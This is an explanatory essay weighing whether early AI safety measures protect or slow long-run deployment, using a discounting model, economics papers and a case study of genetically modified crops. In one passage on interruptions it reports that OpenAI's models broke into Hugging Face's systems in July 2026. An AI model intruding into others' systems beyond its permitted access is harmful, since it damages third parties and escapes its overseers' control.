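# Whether early safety measures protect or slow the long-run deployment of AI

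## The two claims and how they can be tested

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) try to prevent their systems from doing harm by testing models before release, limiting what users may do with them, monitoring them in use and releasing them in stages. These measures are called safeguards, and a company practises voluntary safety when it spends more on them than the law requires at the time. Voluntary safety takes money and time immediately, but people disagree about how it affects the spread of AI over the following decades. Similar disagreements arose earlier about nuclear power, genetically modified crops, mining and oil.

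The protection claim is that early safeguards lead to wider deployment of a technology, because they prevent accidents and scandals that would cause a backlash. A backlash here means organised or widespread public opposition that harms a technology's makers through boycotts, protest, lawsuits or votes. The slowdown claim is that early safeguards reduce deployment, because they add cost, alarm the public and create legal obstacles. Both claims concern total deployment over many years, so a safeguard that delays a product by six months can still increase deployment in the long run.

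### The claims as applied to AI

Just Security's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment*, an essay from early 2025, argues that early safety measures protect long-run deployment because "breaking things is the surest way to put the brakes on progress." It argues that a single large disaster in cybersecurity, infrastructure or biotechnology would turn an already wary public against AI, and lawmakers would respond with broad restrictions. The essay recommends light government oversight, including expert testing of models and a central system for reporting incidents. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* takes a similar view, calling both the near absence of federal AI regulation in the United States and any draconian pause "politically unsustainable".

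David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, makes the opposite claim, that regulation would slow deployment. In August 2026 he wrote that a regulatory agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI", after the American state offices that license drivers, and would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval". Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries do well under safety rules, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food inspectors. This example shows that a regulated industry can be large, but not whether the rules made it larger or smaller.

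Under the slowdown claim, the simplest harm is lost time. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* (2026) notes that two bills to spread driverless cars failed in Congress, and that more than 278,000 people died in motor traffic from 2018 to 2024. The article concedes that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths. The harm from the delay is the number of deaths they would have prevented, which depends on how many driverless cars would have been on the road in those years and how safe those early models were.

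A separate worry is that warnings about AI alarm the public. The investor Gavin Baker blames Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, for feeding the public hostility that now obstructs data centers (71% of Americans oppose one in their area, according to a Gallup survey that Platformer cites). *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (Hong, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in September 2026 that "scaring people is unnecessary". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that such talk could lead voters to demand regulation and make buyers hesitate. Huang objects to the warnings, but he wants companies to put engineering effort into safety. A company can install a safeguard without predicting catastrophe, so proof that warnings frighten people would not prove that safeguards frighten them too.

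In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Amodei denies that the warnings are the main cause of the hostility and attributes it to a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. Andrew Ng shares Baker's fear of exaggerated alarm, but his *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) describes a large British study in which the message that AI will cause human extinction largely failed to persuade people. Messages about AI in warfare and about the environment were more effective, and messages about job loss and harm to children moved people to act. These findings are evidence against blaming talk of extinction, but they do not rule out that Amodei contributed to the hostility, since Amodei has also warned about job losses. Openly resisting safety rules is also risky for a company. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* predicts that the more OpenAI works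 to stifle regulation, the angrier the public will become.

Jack Clark's *GPT2 five years on* (2024) raises the legal worry. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "Policy is a ratchet", meaning that a government will have at least as much power in future as it is given today. He had therefore grown wary of proposals to license AI development, and cited the apparent chilling effect of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Because the argument is about government powers, it applies to voluntary safety measures only where lawmakers later turn a company's own practice into a legal duty.

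People on every side of this debate cite nuclear power. Just Security blames accidents for the industry's setbacks, Ng blames overblown fear, and Clark blames the industry's regulator. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that David Robinson, a former OpenAI employee, sees the industry's layers of safeguards as a model for AI. The example cannot decide between these arguments until someone separates the effects of the accidents, the fear and the rules.

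### From safeguard to deployment

Both claims involve the same chain of causes but differ at each link. A safeguard changes the number of trigger events, which are accidents, scandals or disclosures after which opposition or regulation rises sharply. Trigger events change how the public feels and acts. This reaction changes the law, which then changes how much of the technology its makers can deploy and what they earn from it.

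| Link | If early safeguards protect deployment | If early safeguards slow deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard to trigger events | Serious accidents become rarer | Accidents were unlikely anyway, or the safeguard misses the real danger |
| Trigger events to public reaction | Opposition follows accidents, so fewer accidents mean less of it | Opposition grows without accidents, and safeguards feed it |
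| Public reaction to law | Lawmakers see little need to act | Lawmakers make voluntary measures compulsory and then extend them |
| Law to deployment | The bans avoided outweigh the early delay | The early delay outweighs any bans avoided |

A safeguard lowers the chance of a lasting ban by fewer percentage points than it lowers the chance of an accident, because not every accident sets off a backlash and not every backlash ends in a ban. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 20% chance of a serious accident and a safeguard halves it. If half of such accidents set off a backlash and half of all backlashes end in a lasting ban, the safeguard lowers the chance of a ban by 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. That reduction may still justify the safeguard if a ban would wipe out most of the technology's future sales, but it may not if the safeguard is expensive.

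It matters whether a safeguard reduces harm, is merely visible, or both, because people who hear of it may feel safer or may infer that there is something to fear. Software that watches for misbehaviour inside a company's training system can prevent accidents without anybody outside knowing about it, in which case it has no direct effect on public opinion. A label that changes nothing about the product can affect only opinion. Many measures both reduce harm and influence opinion. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic commits to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators may catch dangerous faults, and anyone can read the announcement. Amodei justifies the step by the damage that more capable, badly behaved AI agents could do. A developer might accept that argument and adopt the safeguard even if it slowed deployment, so whether safety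 spending is right does not depend only on the two claims.

The length of an interruption matters as much as its cause. OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July 2026, and a month earlier the Trump administration had temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model; Kahn mentions both. These were brief suspensions. A durable restriction is a ban, moratorium or costly approval rule that outlasts the event behind it by years, and its cost can compound. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* explains how. Makers of a new technology usually learn to produce it more cheaply as they produce more, roughly according to a power law:

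C(X) = C₁ · X^(−b)

Here X is the total number of units produced so far, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b measures how fast the makers learn. With b at 0.32, every doubling of total production cuts the unit cost by a fifth. A two-week halt postpones the next doubling by about two weeks. A twenty-year ban largely stops the learning where it applies, while competing technologies keep getting cheaper. The formula also supports an argument for the slowdown claim, because a safeguard that keeps early production small limits how much the makers learn.

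### The dilemma of control

The British historian of science David Collingridge described a difficulty in governing any new technology. Early on, nobody knows enough about its harms to regulate it well, because many appear only once people use it on a large scale. By the time the harms are clear, companies, workers and customers depend on the technology and resist change. He drew mainly on experience from the 1960s and 1970s, including nuclear power, pollution and the car.

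*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, shows that history refutes the literal version of the dilemma, in which good control is impossible. Regulators have coped well where a new technology causes harm in familiar ways, as when a new engine emits gases whose effects chemists already understand. They have also coped well where engineers could build precautions into equipment and procedures. Airliners, for example, have redundant systems, trained crews and standard designs, and fatal accidents in civil aviation have declined for decades. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm is new, where the danger depends on how people respond to the technology, or where the technology, like much of AI, is a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities.

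Amodei applies the dilemma to AI in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, arguing that binding rules drafted in 2023 or 2024 would probably have missed the most serious dangers and burdened companies with pointless paperwork. Anthropic therefore backed laws that required only disclosure. In Amodei's judgement, the dangers had become clear enough by 2026 to justify mandatory testing by outside experts and a government power to block releases, as in aircraft certification. Amodei also fears that policymakers' early steps are at least a year behind the technology.

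Timing therefore affects both claims. A safeguard designed before anyone knows what will go wrong may guard against the wrong accident, in which case it delays deployment without preventing harm. A safeguard introduced after an accident is too late to prevent the backlash. Voluntary measures have an advantage because a company can revise its own tests in a week, much faster than a legislature can change a law. Collingridge thought of entrenchment as a problem for society, but a developer that fears a ban may see it as protection and conclude that the safest course is to acquire millions of users before opponents organise.

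### Why the historical record is hard to read

Companies and governments tend to adopt safeguards where they already expect opposition. If the industries that expect the most opposition adopt the most safeguards and also meet the most protest, a simple comparison will make safeguards look like the cause of the protest. This problem is familiar in medical research. People who take heart drugs die of heart disease more often than people who do not, because doctors prescribe the drugs to those with bad hearts.

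The choice of cases adds a bias of its own. AI Impacts, a research group, set out to find technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to pursue and yet held back from. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied three:

- Geoengineering, here the deliberate cooling of the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. Climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented research into it.
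- Nuclear power met bans in some countries and, in the United States, safety oversight that AI Impacts credits with a tenfold rise in construction costs.
- Human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines more than a month sooner. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several by the usual route.

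All three ended in restraint because only cases that did so were included. They therefore cannot show how often early safeguards lead to restriction, and they can easily suggest the wrong answer. Suppose governments later restricted 20 of 100 technologies that began with strong safeguards, and 10 of 20 that began without any. A historian who studied only the 30 restricted technologies would find that two thirds had early safeguards, and might well blame the safeguards. But governments restricted 50% of the technologies without safeguards and only 20% of those with them.

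The collection is better evidence about how restraint works once it exists. Even without an accident, opponents of geoengineering experiments object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, which is partly because they stop the experiments that could test it. AI Impacts observes that regulators take the blame when they approve something that goes wrong and get little credit when they approve something useful, which helps to explain why restrictions last. The group is unsure what part accidents play. Critics of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. Those events may have caused the opposition, or they may just be the most memorable examples opponents can cite.

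*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) selects its cases differently. It examines nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, mainly because influential people already propose them as models for AI. Including the Internet helps, since it spread with little restriction. But choosing famous cases still selects technologies that people argued about. Both lists leave out those that caused no controversy, including any that avoided it because their makers were careful.

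Even a perfect list would lack half of the comparison. The effect of a safeguard S on the chance of a durable restriction R is

P(R with S) − P(R without S)

for the same technology in the same society, and history supplies only one of the two terms. That a ban followed an accident does not mean the ban was certain once the accident had happened, or unlikely before it. A safeguard that works is harder still to credit, because the disaster it prevented leaves no record.

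### Evidence that can separate the claims

Researchers can better estimate how a technology would have fared under different safety measures by comparing similar products launched differently, or the same product under different rules, as with genetically modified crops in Europe and North America. These comparisons are less reliable when the cases differ in other ways. For example, France welcomed nuclear plants while Italy banned them, but the two countries differ in much besides their safety rules.

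Before-and-after studies become far more useful with a control group. Just Security cites a statistical analysis that associates the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 with a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. As cited, the figure has no comparison group, and AI Impacts dates the regulation and public opposition that held back nuclear building to around 1970, nine years before the accident. A stronger design takes the change in the affected group and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that the event did not touch:

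effect = (affected after − affected before) − (control after − control before)

The subtraction removes the effect of whatever was happening to both groups, such as a recession. It gives the right answer only if the two groups' outcomes would have moved in parallel without the event, which researchers can partly check by comparing them in the years before it.

Randomised survey experiments are the cleanest way to test whether safeguards change public opinion. A researcher tells a randomly chosen group about a precaution, tells the others nothing, and compares their answers. Because chance decides who reads about the precaution, prior fear of the technology cannot explain an average difference between the groups. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a March 2026 trial of this kind, in which Social Change Lab, a group that studies social movements, measured how willing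 3,467 British adults were to act over different harms from AI. The researchers registered their plan beforehand, which guards against selecting favourable results afterwards. The trial varied the harm people considered rather than the safeguard, so it bears on which harms move people to act, not on whether precautions calm them. The willingness to act that people report in a survey may also fade long before any legislature votes.

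## When delay for safety pays: a simple model

A developer with a product ready to launch can release it now, or first spend a year on a safeguard that makes a later restriction less likely. Waiting certainly loses a year's profit, while the restriction might never come even without the safeguard. A simple model can compare the two losses. The model leaves out rivals, which matter in two ways. They may push a developer towards speed, as University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports, and their accidents may bring rules for everyone.

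### The value of a product that may be restricted

The model uses seven quantities:

- p is the developer's yearly profit when no restriction is in force.
- r is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the developer marks down future money.
- h is the hazard rate, the chance per year that a restriction arrives, given that it has not yet arrived.
- f is the share of profit that the restriction removes.
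- T is the number of years the restriction lasts.
- d is the number of years by which the safeguard delays the launch.
- c is the cost of the safeguard in today's money, apart from the delay.

At a discount rate r, profit that arrives t years from now is worth e^(−rt) times as much as profit today. A profit of p a year forever is therefore worth p/r. With p = 1 and r = 0.10, the stream is worth 10, or ten years' profit.

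A restriction takes away fp a year for T years. Valued on the day it begins, the loss is (fp/r)(1 − e^(−rT)). The developer does not know when that day will come, so the loss needs a further discount. Averaging e^(−rt) over all possible arrival times, each weighted by its probability density h·e^(−ht), gives h/(r + h). Subtracting the expected loss from p/r gives the value of launching now:

V(h) = (p/r) [1 − f(1 − e^(−rT)) h/(r + h)]

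A safeguard changes the hazard rate from h to h′ and delays launch by d years, so the product is worth e^(−rd)·V(h′) − c. The safeguard pays if this exceeds V(h), the product's value without it. The formula assumes constant profit, at most one restriction, and a hazard that begins only at launch.

### What a year of delay buys

Let p = 1, r = 0.10, f = 0.8 and d = 1, and let the hazard rate without the safeguard be 0.10. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any industry. The table gives values before subtracting c.

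| Length of restriction | Hazard rate with safeguard | Launch now | Launch a year later with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 0.04 | 6.00 | 6.98 |
| Permanent | 0.08 | 6.00 | 5.83 |
| Permanent | 0.12 | 6.00 | 5.10 |
| Five years | 0.04 | 8.43 | 8.23 |
| Five years | 0.08 | 8.43 | 7.78 |
| Five years | 0.12 | 8.43 | 7.49 |

If the restriction would be permanent, the safeguard that cuts the hazard rate to 0.04 is worth buying for anything up to 0.98, almost a full year's profit. A safeguard that cuts the rate only to 0.08 loses money even if it is free. The break-even rate is about 0.073, so a year's delay has to reduce the hazard by at least 27% to be worthwhile.

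If the restriction would last only five years, delaying isn't worthwhile even with the large cut in the hazard rate. The rate would have to fall below 0.028, a cut of 72%, to justify the year's delay. With the safeguard that achieves 0.04, delaying is worthwhile only if the restriction would last at least 6.8 years. The case for delay therefore depends mainly on how effective the safeguard is and how long the restriction would last. The history of genetically modified crops offers some evidence on how long real restrictions last.

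In the rows with a hazard rate of 0.12, the safeguard makes a restriction more likely, perhaps because it alarms people or gives lawmakers a rule to copy. The developer then loses value from both the delay and the higher hazard. Even with no delay, the value under a permanent restriction would fall from 6.00 to 5.64.

*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) derives a rule for such choices that covers cases from animal maturation to retirement. The rule is to wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and to act when its growth slows to that rate. The year of work that cuts the hazard rate to 0.04 raises V from 6.00 to 7.71, a continuous growth rate of 25%, well above the 10% discount rate. Cutting it only to 0.08 raises V by 7%, which is less than the discount rate, so the developer should not wait.

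The same rule shows when to stop delaying. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, assumes that a benchmark month of safety work removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard. That figure can serve as an example of steady progress, although it does not concern the hazard of a restriction. At that pace, a developer facing a permanent restriction should wait about 23 months. The first year of waiting adds 1.15 to the product's value, the next eleven months add 0.31, and further delay reduces it. A developer facing a five-year restriction should not wait at all, because V grows at slightly less than 10% a year from the start.

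Impatience can reverse the result. A young company whose investors demand a 20% annual return would lose by waiting for the large cut, even if the restriction it risked were permanent. Its value would be 3.55 if it waited and 3.67 if it didn't. Profit growth makes waiting more attractive. If profits rise by 5% a year whether or not the developer has launched, r − 0.05 replaces r in the formula, and the same safeguard raises the value from 9.33 to 12.26.

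Two of the model's simplifications may distort the cost of delay, in opposite directions. The factor e^(−rd) may overstate it, because a developer that has to wait can see whether the market collapses before paying for the launch. *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) proves that a forced delay costs less than plain discounting implies when this option is counted and an immediate launch would have been best. The model also starts the hazard at launch, although a restriction might arrive during the delay. If the hazard starts today instead, the large cut raises the value to 6.78, not 6.98.

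### Learning by waiting and learning by using

Economists have studied how fast a whole society should adopt a technology that may prove harmful. In their models, delay prevents damage from the technology rather than a ban on it. In both cases, though, delay sacrifices some output for certain to reduce the risk of a loss that may be hard to undo.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have already switched cannot switch back, and the damage they do is proportional to how capable the technology has become. Society learns about the risk by waiting, because each year without a disaster lowers the probability of one, however many sectors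 have switched.

A sector should switch when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the yearly chance of a disaster multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and the value lost if it can't. The least dangerous sectors should switch first, and adoption typically starts slowly and then accelerates. If every sector could switch back, the expected loss would be zero, and society should adopt the technology as soon as it was more productive. The results therefore depend on irreversibility and on the assumption that society learns as much by waiting as by using the technology.

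In the model's numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%. If a disaster is going to happen, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors that have adopted the new technology then can't switch back. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Faster growth justifies slower adoption here because a more capable technology does more damage, and because the benefits lost to a short delay are small relative to the future benefits. Adoption is also slow because learning is slow. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower its probability only to 8.4%.

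Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. There are two periods, and a harmful technology reveals itself in the first with a probability equal to the share of the economy that adopts it. If nobody uses it, nobody learns anything. Let the benefit of full adoption be b per period and the damage, if the technology is harmful, be D, which is larger than b. Let μ be the probability that it is harmful and δ the weight on the second period. If society can reverse its decision, full adoption in the first period is worth

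b − μD + δ(1 − μ)b

because society keeps the technology in the second period only if it has proved harmless. With b = 1, D = 4 and δ = 0.9, a society that could not learn would adopt only if μ were below 25%. A society that learns by using should adopt at once for any μ up to 39%, accepting an expected loss at first in return for the information. (The 39% follows from the expression above; the threshold printed in Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign where this expression requires a plus.)

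If adoption is irreversible, information helps only the part of the economy that has not yet adopted. Its value is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share adopting in the first period. The value is zero if nobody adopts, because nothing is learned, or if everyone does, because nobody is left to use the information. With the same numbers, the prospect of learning lowers the optimal initial adoption share from 100% to about 69% when μ is 20%, and raises it from zero to about 47% when μ is 26%.

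The two papers therefore differ mainly on whether AI's harms will show up in testing or only in use. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works well for drugs and other physical products, but doubts that it can reveal how students or social media users will change their behaviour. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help learning, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. A year of testing before launch helps a developer most with dangers that a laboratory can reproduce. The developer may learn more about other dangers from a small release that it can withdraw than from a longer delay.

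### When regulation depends on what developers do

The single-developer model treats h as a fixed number for each safeguard. Many models of AI policy also treat the law as fixed; *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), for instance, sets a minimum level of safety from outside the model. In reality, lawmakers respond to the industry, and some recent models include that response.

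Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, gives a political version of Collingridge's dilemma, in which h falls as an industry grows. Growing companies gain money, employees and public sympathy, which they can use to win votes before policymakers have learned which rule they want. Callander's example is the cryptocurrency industry, the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections.

Suppose that the hazard disappears after five years on the market because the industry has become too strong to restrict. The large cut then raises the value under a permanent restriction from 7.47 to 8.01, a gain little more than half as large as before, because political strength now provides some of the protection against restriction that safety provided. Callander argues that this strength grows but does not estimate how fast, and a larger industry may also face more opposition.

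In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the regulator responds to evidence about the product. A developer can release an algorithm to a limited group in the first period, and the results help show whether a full release would do harm. The chance of getting an answer rises steeply at first as the test group grows. In one version of the formula, testing on a quarter of the sample needed for certainty gives a 50% chance. Under the paper's recommended policy, the regulator first decides whether the product needs such a test, then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real case of a developer limiting its own launch to learn about risks.

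Under this policy, a test can lead to a ban as well as prevent one. A developer gains from testing early if it expects good results, but would prefer no test if it fears bad ones. The outcome depends on how reversible a release is and on whether the regulator weighs evidence correctly. Neither Callander's argument nor this model accounts for the possibility that the safeguard itself frightens the public, so neither can be used to estimate how likely the 0.12 rows of the table are.

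Whether delay is worthwhile also depends on the form of the eventual law. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) compares advance prohibitions with liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it occurs. Liability does better in many of the cases studied, because companies then take possible harm into account without losing a technology that may prove safe. If the law a developer fears would take only 20% of its profit instead of 80%, the large cut in hazard no longer justifies a year's delay, even when the law is permanent (8.53 with the delay, 9.00 without). But liability gives the developer another reason to prevent harm, since it would have to pay for any harm it causes.

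### The developer's gain and society's gain

A safeguard can be a bad investment for the developer but good for society as a whole, because it also affects users and people who never chose the product. Suppose that users gain 0.5 a year beyond what they pay, that the product does 0.5 a year of harm to outsiders, and that a permanent restriction would cut all these amounts by 80%. Society's net gain is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5, or 1 a year, and the product is worth 6.00 to society as well as to the developer. A safeguard that takes a year, halves the harm and cuts the hazard rate to 0.08 lowers the product's value to the developer to 5.83. But it raises society's net gain to 1.25 a year and the product's value to society to 7.29.

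A visible safeguard that reassures lawmakers without reducing harm can have the opposite effect. If the product does 2 a year of damage to outsiders, society loses a net 0.5 a year and would be better off with the restriction. A safeguard that cuts the hazard rate to 0.04 still raises the developer's value from 6.00 to 6.98, but increases society's loss from 3.00 to 3.49.

Society may also be more patient than the developer. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses 3%. At 4%, a year's delay reduces a product's value by 3.9%, compared with 9.5% at the developer's 10%. But delay also harms society in other ways. The welfare formula in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes a yearly cost of withholding an AI model and the harm that accumulates before its release.

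In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage, and sometimes they adopt it in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation may be profitable for a social media platform but disastrous for democracy. Guerreiro and colleagues add that developers may honestly believe their products are safer than others think. A tax on realised harm then doesn't slow them enough, because optimistic developers expect to pay little.

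Customers can provide part of the incentive to invest in AI safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) analyzes a market in which businesses build on an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. The provider can therefore charge them more for a safer model, and competition among these businesses generally raises its spending on safety. Audits and fines raise that spending further but may slow adoption, while subsidies raise both safety and profits at public expense.

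A developer's interests may also align more closely with society's when it delays access for only some users. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) studies AI that helps both to repair software and to attack it. Defenders need extra time because they must build and test a repair, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Giving defenders the model first was the developer's best choice in 80–95% of the simulated cases, although its losses from delay can still differ from society's. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) finds that the value of wider access can justify a shorter head start for defenders, combined with liability for only part of the harm.

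## How opposition to genetically modified crops became law

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have changed in the laboratory, often by inserting a gene from another species. American farmers began planting GM crops on a large scale in 1996, and more than 90% of the soya and maize they now grow is modified. European farmers grow almost no GM crops. Europe had stricter rules from the beginning, so the contrast seems to support the claim that early safety measures slow long-run deployment. But Monsanto, the American company that led the business, dropped a cautious strategy a few years before the opposition became powerful, and several people involved blame the backlash on that decision.

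### Monsanto asks for regulation

In late 1986 four Monsanto executives visited Vice President George Bush at the White House and asked the government to regulate modified food, although the company had none to sell yet. They thought official rules would reassure a nervous public. Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), in *Biotechnology Food*, reconstructed the episode for the New York Times from company records, court documents and interviews. Monsanto had already been lobbying for some time. When the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doubted that his agency should oversee field tests, company executives persuaded him by raising the prospect of congressional hearings. By 20 June 1986, before the visit to Bush, President Reagan had approved the main federal framework, which divided oversight among existing agencies (Reagan Library, 1986).

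Monsanto also planned to win over its critics. A draft strategy from October 1986 listed the main obstacles as organised environmental groups, opportunistic politicians and reporters who knew little about the subject. Under the draft, consumer and environmental groups would regularly advise the company. Earle Harbison, then Monsanto's president, expected persuasion to take at least ten years. He and his colleagues believed the foods were safe overall but thought it reasonable for people to worry about allergens, unknown toxins and effects on the environment.

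Consultation under this plan did not protect Monsanto from opposition to its first product. The product was a growth hormone, made by modified bacteria, that increases the milk yield of cows. Some executives objected strongly, fearing a national outcry because children drink milk. Family farmers feared that more milk would mean lower prices, some supermarket chains shunned the hormone, and several dairy states moved to ban it. Harbison later called the choice of product a mistake.

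The strategy changed in the early 1990s, after Harbison retired and Robert Shapiro took charge of the agricultural division. Shapiro believed science had settled the safety question and that modified crops would do the world good. He dropped the slow consultation and used Monsanto's influence in Washington to get products to market faster. Will Carpenter, who had led the biotechnology strategy group, told Eichenwald and colleagues he had warned Shapiro against the change. Carpenter was defending his own plan, but Shapiro's later statements support much of his account. At a Greenpeace conference in 1999, Shapiro admitted that the company had shown "condescension or indeed arrogance" in promoting modified foods.

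### The American policy of 1992

On 26 May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced a federal policy on genetically modified food. Companies would not need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, and they would decide for themselves whether to test it. The policy also ruled out compulsory labels, on the grounds that a label might suggest a reason for concern.

Some of the FDA's own scientists disagreed. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist who worked on the policy, wrote that inserting a gene into a plant can create toxins by accident and that the industry had no data to show otherwise. The director of the agency's veterinary centre wanted tests and a government review of every modified food before sale. Monsanto's executives had considered much the same concerns reasonable six years earlier.

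Jeremy Rifkin, an American activist who had spent more than a decade trying to stop biotechnology experiments, called the announcement "the turning point". He immediately began campaigning for a worldwide moratorium. He told other groups that the United States would let companies sell modified food without tests or labels, and he said that dozens of small farming, consumer and animal rights organisations in more than 30 countries supported the campaign. Rifkin told Eichenwald and colleagues that if the FDA had required tests and labels, "it would have been more difficult for us to mobilize the opposition".

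Rifkin's statement is direct evidence for the protection claim, but he made it almost nine years after the event. He had campaigned against the milk hormone before 1992 and would surely have kept campaigning under a stricter policy. The statement also suited his side's demand at the time, since 54 organisations had recently petitioned the FDA to take modified foods off the market until they had been tested and labelled. Rifkin could only guess how a campaign against tested, labelled food would have gone.

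Some independent evidence supports Rifkin's claim that safeguards would have made organising harder. Christina Desser, a lawyer who helped raise money for the campaign, said that its organisers approached hundreds of foundations in late 1998 and told them that the government let companies regulate themselves. The foundations then gave several million dollars. People in the industry also thought the policy was a mistake. Thomas Urban, the retired head of the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred, said that Monsanto should have insisted on labels, and Roger Salquist, who had run the company behind the first modified tomato, asked how anyone could argue against labels. These opinions are also hindsight, but the donations suggest that the absence of rules was a persuasive argument at the time. The evidence does not support anything stronger than Rifkin's claim.

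### Labelled purée and unlabelled soya

Britain is a closer comparison, because two genetically modified foods reached its shops in the same year in very different ways. One was a tomato purée from Zeneca, a British drugs and seeds company, and the other was a group of ingredients made from Monsanto's soya. The same scientific committee had examined both, and Lord Donoughue told the UK Parliament that both were approved in February 1995.

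Zeneca's tomatoes softened more slowly than ordinary ones, so they survived transport better and made a thicker purée. Derek Burke, who chaired the committee, described the launch in an article published with Midgley (1997), in *Unnaturally concerned*. Zeneca sold purée instead of fresh tomatoes because it expected customers to worry about eating the DNA in the seeds. It also worked with the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway to label the cans, which they began selling in February 1996 at a lower price than conventional brands. The Independent's *Canned tomatoes get gene treatment* reported that the purée had taken half the market in those chains within a year.

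Monsanto's soya carried a gene that let it survive the weedkiller glyphosate, which helped farmers control weeds but gave shoppers no noticeable benefit. American farmers mixed it with ordinary soya, and the mixture began to arrive in Europe in autumn 1996. Soya went into about 60% of processed foods. Burke's committee had no safety concerns and the law did not require a label, but retailers provided some information voluntarily. They could not offer an unmodified alternative, because keeping the two kinds apart would have required the American grain trade to clean harvesters between crops and use separate trucks, grain stores and rail wagons all the way to the ports. Consumers rejected that explanation and organised boycotts. European biotechnology companies were exasperated with Monsanto because they thought it had undermined their efforts to build public confidence.

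Durant and Lindsey (2000), in *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*, a study for Parliament's science office, argue that before the soya arrived, people could choose whether to buy a few clearly labelled modified products, but afterwards most people would soon be eating modified ingredients whether they wanted to or not. This change brought together environmental organisations, consumer groups, organic farmers and public figures who had not previously worked as a coalition.

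The label was not the only difference between the products, although the shared country, committee and approval date make the comparison attractive. An earlier product, the vegetarian cheese that British shops began selling in 1991, shows this. It was made with an enzyme from modified microbes instead of one taken from calves.

| | Vegetarian cheese | Tomato purée | Soya ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
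| Arrival in Britain | 1991 | February 1996 | Autumn 1996 |
| Label showing genetic modification | None at first | Yes | Not required until September 1998 |
| Benefit to the shopper | No animal enzyme | Lower price | None visible |
| Ordinary version on sale beside it | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Early reaction | Little concern | Strong sales | Boycotts |

The cheese caused little concern even though its first packets did not mention genetic modification, so a missing label was not enough to provoke opposition. Both products that shoppers accepted offered them a benefit, and in both cases they could choose an alternative. Either of these may have mattered more than the label.

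### Whether shoppers really accepted the purée

The purée's sales may also exaggerate how much people liked it. For *Big brother doesn't understand you*, Quaife interviewed food-industry staff who had worked on the launch and concluded that they had confused promotion with market research. One retailer had put the cans in shops where purée already sold well, mainly in towns with many students, who were short of money and readier to try new things. Another interviewee said that the product would have failed if he and his colleagues had not pressed the supplier to cut the price by two pence. The leaflets in the shops mostly presented the case for the technology.

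Quaife also questions what sales of the purée show about shoppers' views. Many shoppers were in a hurry and reached for the cheapest can. A Lancaster University study at the time, paid for by the food company Unilever, found that some people bought modified food because they felt that nobody could stop it. In that study, the purée's price attracted support but its improved texture did not. Quaife suggests that the customers who had thought about the technology may mostly have been those who paid more to avoid it. Retailers had little wish to find out what customers thought, and one told Quaife that customers became concerned about genetic engineering only when somebody asked them about it.

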